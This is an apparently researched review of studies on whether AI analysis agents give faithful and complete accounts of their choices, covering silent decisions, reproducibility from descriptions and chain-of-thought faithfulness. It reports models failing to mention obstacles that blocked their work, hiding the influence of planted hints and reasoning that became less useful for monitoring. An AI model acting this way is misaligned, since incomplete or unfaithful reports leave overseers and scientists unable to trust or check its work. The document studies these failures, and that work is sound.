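BLAST's developers found a bug, but it was narrower than the one Shah and colleagues had described. In 2012 they had added a shortcut that made BLAST ignore low-scoring preliminary matches once its list was full. They said the shortcut seemed to cause problems only when matches contained very many gaps, places where one sequence has letters that the other lacks. They removed it in version 2.8.1.

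In *An overly aggressive optimization in BLASTN and MegaBLAST* (2019), Cock then ran the test case on 15 versions of BLAST. With duplicate sequences removed from the database, the five oldest versions and version 2.8.1 gave the same answers when asked for one match as when the top result was taken from a full search, but the nine versions between them did not.

With the duplicates left in, the fix resolved nine of the ten queries. For the tenth, the best match was 137 letters long, with one mismatch and one gap, and scored 243, but BLAST returned a perfect match of 130 letters that scored 241. When the user asks for one match, BLAST keeps only ten candidates internally. *BLAST-QC* (Torkian, Hann and colleagues, 2020) explains that this limit applies before the final stage, which takes full account of gaps. The database contained 16 copies of the second-best match, which probably filled all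 ten places.

So the option doesn't simply keep the best match, nor does BLAST simply stop at the first good one. The second account also persists in *iBLAST*, a 2021 paper that describes the option as biased towards the first matches.

A model trained on this literature could have learned any of these accounts. If an agent sets the option to 1 and explains that it wanted the best match, the explanation may be faithful, because the agent's mistaken belief about the option may have caused the choice. The run record would be accurate too. To find the problem, somebody would have to know how BLAST works or repeat the search without the limit. Torkian and colleagues recommend leaving the option at its default and sorting the results afterwards.

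Even a correct explanation of a setting may apply to only some versions of the software. *FairFlow* compares BLAST releases from 2015 and 2022 and finds that the best matches had identical scores but substantially different E-values (the number of equally good matches expected by chance). An E-value cutoff copied from an old paper may therefore keep a different set of matches today.

### Do models use the results they cite?

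An agent that tunes settings will often cite the last result to explain a new value, saying, for example, that it lowered a threshold because the previous run found too little. Researchers can test such claims by leaving the model's earlier choices in the prompt but shuffling their outcomes, so that a success may appear beside a choice that failed. If the model does just as well, the real outcomes weren't helping it, even if its explanations cited them.

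In most of these experiments, models choose genes rather than parameter values, but the procedure is similar. The model names a batch of genes to switch off or alter, learns from existing data which had the desired effect (the "hits"), and names the next batch. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) introduced an agent of this kind and reported that the agent used both its prior knowledge and the experimental results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave the same agent shuffled results on five data sets and found that it did no better with the real ones. Wainrib and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model and different data. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, instead compared prompts that showed which genes were hits with prompts that only listed the genes tested.

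| Experiment | Model | Measure | Real results | Shuffled | No results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hits, average of five data sets | 53.1 | 54.1 | – |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, average of ten tasks | 21.8 | – | 20.1 |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hits, average of ten tasks | 29.3 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Hits relative to random choice | 3.86 | – | 3.55 |
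| Edwards and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hits relative to random choice | 4.71 | – | 4.38 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to feedback. Two small open models also found slightly more hits with shuffled results than with real ones. However, the researchers counted hits and did not compare which genes the models chose, so a model could have reacted to the results by choosing different genes that were no better.

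Sonnet 4.6 clearly used the results, since it found 44% more hits with them than without them, and the gain vanished when Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the labels. But the software also gave the model a hint by listing the most common opening letters of the successful genes' names. Related genes often have similar names, so some of the gain may have come from this list rather than the model's own reading of the results. Shuffling the labels would probably have made the list useless too.

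The gains in *Biology-in-the-loop* are much smaller. Edwards and colleagues tested five models with and without the results, and all five did better with them, by 8% to 14%. Most of the models' success must therefore have come from prior knowledge of biology and the experiment. If one of these models wrote that it was testing a gene because a related gene had been a hit, there is a good chance it would have picked that gene anyway.

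A researcher has to change one result at a time to explain a single choice. Edwards and colleagues did this with AssayFormer, a small specialised model they had trained to learn from results. In one experiment, hiding the results for either of two genes, KCTD10 and NHLRC2, strongly affected how the model ranked three other genes. The researchers stress that this describes how the model decided and does not establish any biological link between the genes. The experiment explains the ranking faithfully, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but does not justify it.

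*FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helps search for good experimental settings. Shuffling the outcomes in one part of the system did not clearly change the best result or how fast the search progressed. This is only weak evidence that the model ignored the outcomes, because the rest of the system still had the true ones and the margins of error were wide.

### A setting that human authors left out

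Sometimes the results reveal a setting that nobody wrote down. Baker and colleagues found one, which the human authors had left out, while reanalysing a study of the mould *Aspergillus fumigatus* by Hokken and colleagues.

Hokken and colleagues exposed three strains of the mould to the antifungal drug itraconazole. They measured gene activity at 0, 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes, with two samples per strain each time, or 30 in total. They compared each later time with the start. Baker and colleagues first made these comparisons with four separate DESeq2 models, each containing the six samples from the start and the six from one later time.

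The estimated changes in gene activity were almost identical to the published ones, with correlations of at least 0.998. But with the separate models, 31% fewer genes counted as changed than in the published analysis at 120 minutes, and 39% fewer at 240 minutes.

The discrepancy came from the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. They were typically 20% to 26% larger in the separate models. To test whether a gene has changed, DESeq2 divides the estimated change by its standard error. For example, an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6 gives a ratio of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.012. If the standard error is 25% larger, the ratio falls to 2 and the p-value rises to about 0.046. DESeq2 also corrects for testing thousands of genes at once, so a gene like this could easily drop off the list.

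Baker and colleagues inferred from a spreadsheet published with the original paper that Hokken and colleagues had fitted one DESeq2 model to all 30 samples. For each gene, DESeq2 reports a "baseMean", its average count across all the samples in the model, adjusted for how much sequencing each sample received. Four models with different samples should give four different averages, but each gene in the spreadsheet had the same baseMean in all four comparisons.

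A pooled model has more information about how much each gene varies naturally. After estimating an average for each of the five times, it has 30 − 5 = 25 degrees of freedom left to measure that variation, compared with 12 − 2 = 10 in a separate model. When Baker and colleagues switched to the pooled model, the standard errors matched the published ones, and so did the gene counts, very nearly:

| Time | Published | Pooled model |
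|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3,955 | 3,922 |
| 60 minutes | 3,430 | 3,393 |
| 120 minutes | 1,207 | 1,191 |
| 240 minutes | 1,101 | 1,098 |

The choice had an even larger effect on the 186 genes that the original study found to change consistently. The separate models recovered only 82 of them, while the pooled model recovered 181.

Both approaches are defensible. Pooling gives more precise estimates if a gene varies about as much at 240 minutes as at the start, and separate models are safer if it doesn't. The *Bacillus* study left out the same detail, but its published tables contain the same clue, which points to a single model of all 19 samples. The Claude agents' plans therefore matched the original analysis on this point, and the GPT-6 agents' plans did not.

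The spreadsheet shows which model Hokken and colleagues fitted, but not why. They may have wanted the extra precision or just loaded all their samples at once.

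## What the written account leaves out

Baker and colleagues needed a clue in a spreadsheet to work out which statistical model Hokken and colleagues had fitted. A reader who has the code can compare it with the text and see which choices the text omits. The comparison shows how many choices are unexplained or unmentioned, though not whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Several groups have made such comparisons for write-ups by both people and models.

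### Workflows without reasons

Alam and Roy's remark that generated workflows explain little is a general observation in their paper's discussion. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for ten workflows, five for Galaxy and five for Nextflow, and compared each result with a version that the Galaxy or Nextflow community maintains. They judged whether each workflow was complete, correct and usable. They also considered how clear the explanations were, but did not count how many choices came with a reason. The remark can't apply equally to all three models, because Alam and Roy credit Gemini with a clear rationale for each step of its Galaxy workflows.

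Most of the prompts didn't ask for reasons, so a model that simply listed the modules it was asked for hadn't really failed to explain itself. Alam and Roy started with a plain instruction to create a workflow or outline its modules. If the result was faulty, they tried a prompt that cast the model as an expert, and if that failed too, one that asked it to reason step by step and justify its tools. In their results, only GPT-4o needed more than the plain instruction, and only for three workflows.

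The clearest example of a missing reason concerns DNA methylation, a chemical tag on DNA that can affect gene activity. GPT-4o, prompted as an expert, named the right modules for the main steps and added three optional quality checks: Qualimap, Preseq and Picard's CollectHsMetrics. It didn't explain when or why to use them. CollectHsMetrics suits experiments that first capture selected parts of the genome, because it measures how well the capture worked. A researcher who had sequenced the whole genome would have no use for it, but couldn't tell that from the list. GPT-4o also left out the settings for two variants of the laboratory method, so a reader of its workflow wouldn't learn that the right settings depend on how the laboratory prepared the samples.

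In other cases the model left out a practical detail. One workflow counts the genes that overlap on DNA's two strands. GPT-4o told the user to separate the genes by strand, but didn't mention that the usual file format records the strand in its sixth column. Alam and Roy knew what to do and got the right answer by following the steps. They thought a novice might struggle, so whether an account is complete depends partly on who reads it.

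GPT-4o left a step out of another workflow, which matches regions of the mouse genome to genes. The data file labelled chromosomes with plain numbers, while the list of genes used labels such as "chr1" and "chrX", so the matching would have failed without it. The expert prompt fixed this, but Alam and Roy had described the problem in that prompt and told the model to deal with it, so the prompt may not have made the model respond more like an expert in general.

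All three models were current in early 2025 and are well behind today's. The study was also small, with ten workflows and two raters, so it is more useful for its examples than as evidence of how often models leave out their reasons.

### Decisions that only the code shows

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) counted omissions in 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each consisting of a script and a written report, and in 19 analyses by human teams. The analyses came from experiments on how much analysts' choices vary, in which all the analysts used the same data to examine whether football referees are more likely to show dark-skinned players a red card.

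A language model assigns every line of each script either to a decision or to a category of non-decision, such as loading files or drawing plots. It may not skip a line or put the same line in two decisions. If the result doesn't cover the whole script, the software rejects it and prompts the model again. The model also divides the report into claims and everything else, and one sentence may contain several claims. It then links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. Balaji and colleagues call a decision with no such claim a silent decision.

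Suppose a script loads a table, drops every player without a skin-tone rating, fits a regression and draws a graph. Only dropping the players and fitting the regression are decisions. If the report describes the regression but doesn't mention the dropped players, dropping them was a silent decision.

The method found 3,946 decisions in the 223 analyses, or about 18 in each. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were silent, or one or two per analysis. But Balaji and colleagues also found that only about 64% of the decision-making was visible in the text alone for the AI's reports, and 53% for the human ones.

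The share of decisions mentioned (more than 90%) is probably higher than the share revealed (64%) because it is easier to match a sentence to a line of code than to work out the line from the sentence. For example, "we adjusted for player characteristics" clearly refers to the line that adds position, height and weight to the regression, so the decision counts as mentioned. But somebody who had only the sentence couldn't name the three variables. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to a scientist who wants to redo an analysis from its description.

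A report can also misdescribe a decision it mentions. When the AI's reports mentioned a decision, they agreed with the code 92.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the human reports. If these rates apply to the decisions visible in the text, the reports accurately described about 59% of the AI's decisions (0.64 × 0.921) and 45% of the human teams'.

The AI's reports did better on both measures, but this does not show that models document their work better than people do. Only 19 of the 31 human teams had deposited a script, and Balaji and colleagues warn that their method is not equally reliable for the two groups. The AI's reports may also be atypical, because its instructions ranged from neutral ones to orders to find as much support for the hypothesis as possible.

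The rate of silent decisions is particularly uncertain. Claude models did all the reading, and in one comparison the rate roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched from Opus to Sonnet. They have not established which model was more accurate. The figures also come from only one data set and one AI analyst, so it's unclear whether they would hold for a sequencing workflow, where more of the choices are settings of existing programs.

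Because the method starts from the code, it misses choices that the script doesn't record. These include defaults that the script never mentions, such as fastp's cutoff in the trimming example, and regressions that an analyst may have tried but left out of the final script. The three researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that the method sometimes treated two choices as one, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. A report could then state one and omit the other without the method detecting the omission.

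Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. Balaji and colleagues looked at 36 choices that might explain why some of the AI's analyses supported the hypothesis and others didn't. The method used to estimate standard errors was the choice most strongly associated with an analysis's conclusion. This doesn't prove that the method changed the conclusion, because analyses that used different methods also differed in other ways. But Hokken and colleagues' unstated choice also mattered because of its effect on the standard errors, so an account that omits only one decision in 18 may still omit the most important one.

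A form that asks analysts to record their choices will miss any choice its designers did not think to ask about. The researchers who generated the AI analyses had sorted the choices in them into a fixed list of categories, but a third of the 1,120 choices they extracted fit none of the categories. Of the decisions that came up most often in *ForkSCOPE*, 60% had no counterpart in that list, including several that more than half of the analyses had made. Reading the code is more thorough, and extracting the decisions this way cost about $2 per analysis.

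### Tools that papers don't name

Models presumably learn to describe analyses partly from scientific papers, which are incomplete. In January 2026, 3,858 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, mentioned Nextflow, and 2,923 of them had an associated code repository on GitHub. Readers of those 2,923 papers can, in principle, check the text against the code.

In *Supporting Workflow Reproducibility by Linking Bioinformatics Tools across Papers and Executable Code*, Sebe, Ferret and colleagues (2026) manually matched the tools listed in each paper's methods section with those in its code for 15 Nextflow workflows. They found 190 matches, 42 tools that appeared only in the paper and 65 that appeared only in the code.

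One tool can produce several matches, so the papers did not necessarily omit a quarter of the tools. One article used both "CircularMapper" and the abbreviation "CM", while the code used the names of two of the program's components, making four matches for a single tool. The comparison also covered only methods sections, so a tool that an article named elsewhere would count as missing.

Some omissions are harmless, such as that of bgzip, a file-compression tool that appeared only in the code. But Sebe and colleagues also list filtering among the steps that papers leave out, and filtering can change a result. They compared each article with the code as it stood at publication, so later changes to the software don't explain the differences. However, they compared only tool names, so a paper that named Trim Galore would match the code even if it gave the wrong cutoff or none at all.

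Sebe and colleagues built a program called CoPaLink to automate this comparison. On five of the workflows, it scored about 66 out of 100 when it had to find the tools and match them. Matching alone is easier. When the researchers supplied the correct lists of tools, a lookup in two databases of software names scored 85 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed matches, while two small language models scored at most 68.5. CoPaLink could help authors spot likely omissions before submitting a paper, but its error rate is too high for its output to prove that a tool is missing.

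### Repeating an analysis from its description

The most direct way to find out whether a description is sufficient is to give it to somebody else and see whether they get the same result. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, did this with models in both roles. The "analyst" receives a task D, which includes the data and a question, and writes a description W of the steps followed by code C_A. The "inspector" receives W and a few essentials such as the names of the data files, and writes its own code C_I. In symbols:

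C_A ~ f_A(C | D, W)

C_I ~ f_I(C | W)

Here f_A and f_I are the probabilities that each model writes a particular piece of code, given the information after the bar. The description passes if both pieces of code produce the same result, even if the code looks quite different. Zeng and colleagues call a description that passes "reproducible", although reproducing an analysis in the National Academies' sense would mean using the original code. Their test shows whether the description is good enough to replace that code.

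One study used 1,032 data analysis questions from three collections, with five models as analysts and GPT-4o as an inspector that tried to repeat each analysis from the analyst's description. On the hardest collection, DiscoveryBench, descriptions by OpenAI's o3-mini passed between 55% and 72% of the time, depending on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions passed only 13% to 28% of the time, even though its answers were the second most accurate of the five. The contrast was sharper for two kinds of statistical test in the easiest collection. Every model got at least 77% of these questions right, but only 31% to 40% of Claude's descriptions passed. Claude evidently did many analyses correctly without describing them well enough for GPT-4o to repeat them.

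Asking for better descriptions helped. One prompt told the analyst to make sure that a person could replicate the code from the description alone. Another method told the analyst when its description had failed and let it redo the analysis. On DiscoveryBench, the share of descriptions that passed rose as follows:

| Analyst | Ordinary prompt | Asked for a replicable description | Second attempt after a failure |
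|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 49% | 59% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 60% | 72% |

Some of the improvement in the last column may come simply from having two chances to pass.

Letting a model work in several rounds, as an agent does, sometimes made its descriptions worse. When Llama 3.3 could run code, read the output and revise its analysis, its pass rate on DiscoveryBench fell from 24% to 13%. Zeng and colleagues think this happened because its later descriptions referred back to earlier ones, although the prompt asked for a complete description each time. An agent that ends a long session with "I used the same settings as before" creates the same problem, because a colleague who receives only the summary can't look up the earlier settings, even if they are still in the model's prompt.

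Two experienced human analysts also worked through DiscoveryBench, spending about 120 hours each. Their descriptions passed 67% of the time, slightly below o3-mini's best rate. The analysts also got 67% of the answers right, while no model got more than 36%. So o3-mini could describe its analyses about as well as people did, but most of those analyses gave the wrong answer.

Descriptions that passed tended to accompany correct answers. Zeng and colleagues conclude that better reproducibility improves accuracy, and prompts that raised one usually raised the other. The effect of the prompts is reasonable evidence that writing a careful description helps a model with the analysis. The correlation between passing and correctness is weaker evidence, because an easy question makes the analyst more likely to be right and the inspector more likely to do the same thing.

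An incomplete description can still pass. Suppose the analyst drops rows with missing values and doesn't mention it. If GPT-4o also drops them by default, the results will agree and nobody will notice the omission. This could happen often, because different models tend to choose the same tools. A person who handles missing values differently might get a different result from the same text. A human expert checked 350 of the automatic assessments, but checking whether two results agree wouldn't reveal a gap that both models had filled in the same way. A failure doesn't necessarily mean the description was bad, either. The inspector may misread a good description, and Zeng and colleagues counted every analysis whose code didn't run as a failure, however well the model had described it.

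### Obstacles that go unreported

Newer models don't necessarily give fuller accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

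An obstacle of this kind can be harder to discover than a silent decision. In the trimming example, the final script would contain an ordinary fastp command, and the report might describe it accurately without mentioning that Trim Galore was missing. Comparing the script with the report, as Balaji and colleagues do, would show no discrepancy, and an inspector could follow the description and get the same result. The reader would need a log of the failed call or a sentence from the agent to learn that fastp was a substitute.

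A missing data file could do more damage. If an agent can't find the samples from one of four donors and carries on with the other three, its script and report may agree on every step. A reader who doesn't know that there should have been four donors has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. Similarly, the older models in Zeng and colleagues' study wrote better descriptions when the prompt asked for something another person could follow. Models can apparently report more than they do by default, so it is worth asking an agent to list failed calls and any substitutes it used. But the added instructions did not eliminate the omissions in Codex, and a report that mentions no obstacles is only weak evidence that there were none.

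## Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent could accurately report every step, setting and failed call and still be wrong about why it chose a particular step or setting. Comparing the report with the code wouldn't reveal the error, because the code shows only what the agent chose. To test a model's explanation, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the model's choice changes as the explanation implies.

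### Reasons written before and after a call

Many models write a reasoning trace, a text they produce for themselves before acting. Each token a model writes depends on the prompt and on everything written so far, so the trace can be a cause of the tool call that follows it. But the prompt also influences the call directly. In the trimming example, the old script could lead the model to write 20 even if the trace discusses only the quality plot. The model may also favour an action before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found evidence of this in the internal activity of two small models.

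When a user asks for an explanation after a tool call, the model writes a new text based on the conversation so far, which contains the call and its output but no record of the computation behind the call. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that such explanations are therefore unlikely to be genuine introspection. The model may not even have access to its earlier reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi report in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) that the standard chat formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two families of Chinese models, delete this reasoning from the prompt by default. A model asked about a call it made ten steps ago may have to infer a likely reason, much as an outsider would.

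Asking for the explanation in advance doesn't fully solve this problem, because the request can change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself affects the accuracy of its answers.

However, a reasoning trace can greatly affect what a model does. Mouseli and Moayedi gave small models a simulated folder of files, some of them locked, and told them to archive the unlocked log files without touching the locked ones. They sometimes told the model that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to keep track. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were on locked files. With reasoning, between 1.4% and 2.3% were.

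The content of the reasoning was essential, since a row of dots as long as the model's own trace did not bring the same benefit. When the researchers inserted a trace written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on that trace, even though it contradicted the history in the prompt. The trace was therefore a cause of the action in this task. But the task requires working through a series of events, while a model can name a familiar trimming program without any reasoning, so its trace may have less influence on that choice.

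A model can also act against what it has just written. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. The paper offers these only as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Hints planted in the prompt

The best-known way to check a trace is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that suggested answers and other biasing features could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

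Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint. One kind claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was always wrong. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. In those runs, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time, and larger models did not consistently do so more often.

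When a hint influenced their answer, the models acknowledged it 79.4% of the time if it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time if it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. An agent in a long session always has its own earlier choices in the prompt, so it might repeat a setting to stay consistent and give some other reason.

These percentages are imprecise. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier one, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgement was broader. The rate also depends on how the traces are classified. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models found one in 82.6%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) concludes that such a rate is not an objective property of a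 model.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, a difference too large to blame on the method. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A laboratory that keeps an agent's summary but discards the trace may therefore lose the only mention of what influenced the choice.

In these experiments the hint was part of the question, but an agent gets much of its information from files and tool output. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by giving 15 models questions on disputed subjects, along with a clue to the user's views. The clue appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, with identical wording. It either summarized the user's views plainly or consisted of raw material, such as emails,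 from which the model had to infer them.

Gema and colleagues measured how often the answer followed the user's preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the trace behind such an answer stated an intention to tailor it (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of all answers that followed the preference without any such statement is then

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those have a trace that states the intention, the unverbalized adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

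All 15 models stated the intention less often when the clue came from a tool's output than when it came from the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of them, and telling them that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. All 15 also stated the intention less often when they had to infer the preference.

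An old script in the project folder would be the worst kind of clue on both counts, because the agent reads it through a tool and has to infer that somebody preferred a cutoff of 20. The effect may be larger or smaller for software settings, since the clues in this study concerned topics like politics and ethics. The researchers also inserted the tool call themselves, so the models had not decided to look for the clue.

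Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring than its predecessors' reasoning.

### Changing or isolating the stated reason

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models fall for them less often as they improve, and a hint that doesn't influence the answer leaves nothing to measure. Hints also show only whether a model omits a cause the researcher already knows about. To test the reasons a model does give, researchers have to use the ordinary contents of the prompt.

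Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, distinguish two things that "I chose this because of f" could mean. The factor f is necessary if changing it would change the choice. It is sufficient if the choice would stay the same with f in place and the other changeable information gone. Let x be the original input and y = M(x) the model's original choice. If x₋f is the input with f changed, and x₊f is the input with f kept and the rest removed, the two scores are

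PN(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₋f) ≠ y]

PS(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₊f) = y]

The bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers n runs. For example, if changing f alters the choice in two of three runs, PN is 0.67.

Necessity and sufficiency scores can differ even when an explanation is honest. Suppose the quality plot and the old script would each be enough to lead an agent to trim at 20. If only the plot changed, the agent would still trim at 20 because of the script, so the plot scores 0 for necessity. It scores 1 for sufficiency because it would lead to the same choice without the script. A researcher who tested only necessity would wrongly dismiss the agent's claim that it had used the plot.

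Pawar and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the model matched a client to one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about the client. In the other, it scored the risk of a prompt that contained three or four suspicious passages. Each time, the model also had to rank the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers ran each edited input three times and compared the model's ranking with the scores:

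| | Choosing an adviser | Scoring risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the model had ranked its three factors perfectly. Swapping two neighbouring factors gives 0.5, so the rankings of client facts were, on average, a little worse than that.

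The 57.6% comes from a harsh comparison between the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed facts and the lowest-scoring of three named ones. The three named facts had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed facts. So the models named facts about as influential as the top three they left out, which is far better than picking at random. But readers can't assume that a fact missing from the list had little influence.

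Four of the eight "models" are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, so the results cover fewer than eight distinct models. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the adviser task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% with the most. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

### Predicting the next choice

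Mayne and colleagues take a more practical approach. An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a researcher told that an agent trimmed at 20 because quality fell towards the ends of the reads would predict a different setting for reads of even quality.

They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a second question, which differed from the first in at most two details. The predictors always saw the first question and answer, but saw the explanation only half the time. The absolute benefit is the rise in their accuracy, and the "normalized simulatability gain" divides that rise by the room for improvement:

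NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points. The NSG is therefore 0.30, meaning the explanations eliminated a net 30% of the errors.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalized. Using reasoning traces instead of the explanations led to the same conclusion.

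An explanation could help simply by reminding the predictor of relevant medical facts. To check this, Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when they came from stronger models. This is good evidence that a model's explanation contains some information specific to that model, so Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument about introspection is incomplete.

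But even with the best explanations, nearly two thirds of the predictors' errors remained, and between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

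A scientist would rarely want to predict a yes-or-no answer about a patient from a table, so the percentages may not apply to workflows, but the method would. A laboratory could show colleagues an agent's reasons for its settings on one data set and test whether the colleagues got better at guessing its settings on the next.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence, and incomplete if it omits one that did. They illustrate incompleteness with an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time.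 Its explanations often cited age but never gender.

One remedy is to change the answer to fit the explanation. The model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model then lists the factors in the question and deletes those not cited as reasons in the explanation. The first model answers the shortened question in a new session, where it can't see the original. For example, an agent that cited only the quality plot as its reason for a cutoff would have to choose the cutoff again without the old script.

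To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues compare two quantities for each factor c:

CE(c) = Dist(A, A_c)

EE(c) = Pr[E credits c]

CE, the factor's causal effect, is the total variation distance between the model's answers before and after the factor changes. *BiasBusters* uses the same distance for its bias scores. EE is how often the explanation E cites the factor as a reason. If explanations are faithful, they cite factors with large effects more often, so CE and EE correlate strongly.

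The researchers tested this on questions in which a planted hint had changed the model's answer. Removing uncredited factors raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B. Much of this improvement comes from the design, since a hint removed from the question can't influence the answer, while the models' ability to explain themselves did not improve.

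Luo and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore the user's opinion, which improved the correlation, but by less. When the hint still changed Qwen's answer, Qwen acknowledged it only 1.9% of the time, compared with 22.5% without the instruction. An agent told to ignore old scripts might likewise still copy them in some cases and mention it less often.

Removing information is riskier in a workflow than in a quiz, because an agent may rely on a file that identifies the sequencing machine without mentioning that file, and deleting it could lead to a worse choice. The method also can't remove preferences that a model acquired in training, such as a preference for DESeq2 that comes from how often it appeared in the training data, because they aren't in the prompt.

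### Objections to editing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on changing the input suit language models at all. They give three main reasons, starting from assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in earlier tests. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer that changes after an edit may have changed by chance. Models are also sensitive to trivial details such as a comma, so the change may be unrelated to the factor the researcher meant to test. Finally, an edited prompt may be unnatural enough to cause a refusal or other odd behaviour, or the model may ignore the prompt and answer from memory.

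The first two objections are serious for experiments that run each prompt once or twice, and even Pawar and colleagues' three runs are few. But researchers can address both with repetition and controls. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) run every version of a prompt 30 times. They count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by 15 points or less. They exclude edits that fall in between, edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts with any small rewording.

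In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. The original names had caused the error. Chance or a general sensitivity to wording is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, especially since other neutral names also prevented the mistake.

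Unnatural prompts are easier to avoid in science than in many other fields. Mayne and colleagues drew both questions in each pair from the same real data set, and a biologist can likewise replace one real genome or quality plot with another. If a model answers from memory, the test has arguably still worked, because Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that an explanation is not faithful if it cites part of the input but the answer stays the same when that part is removed.

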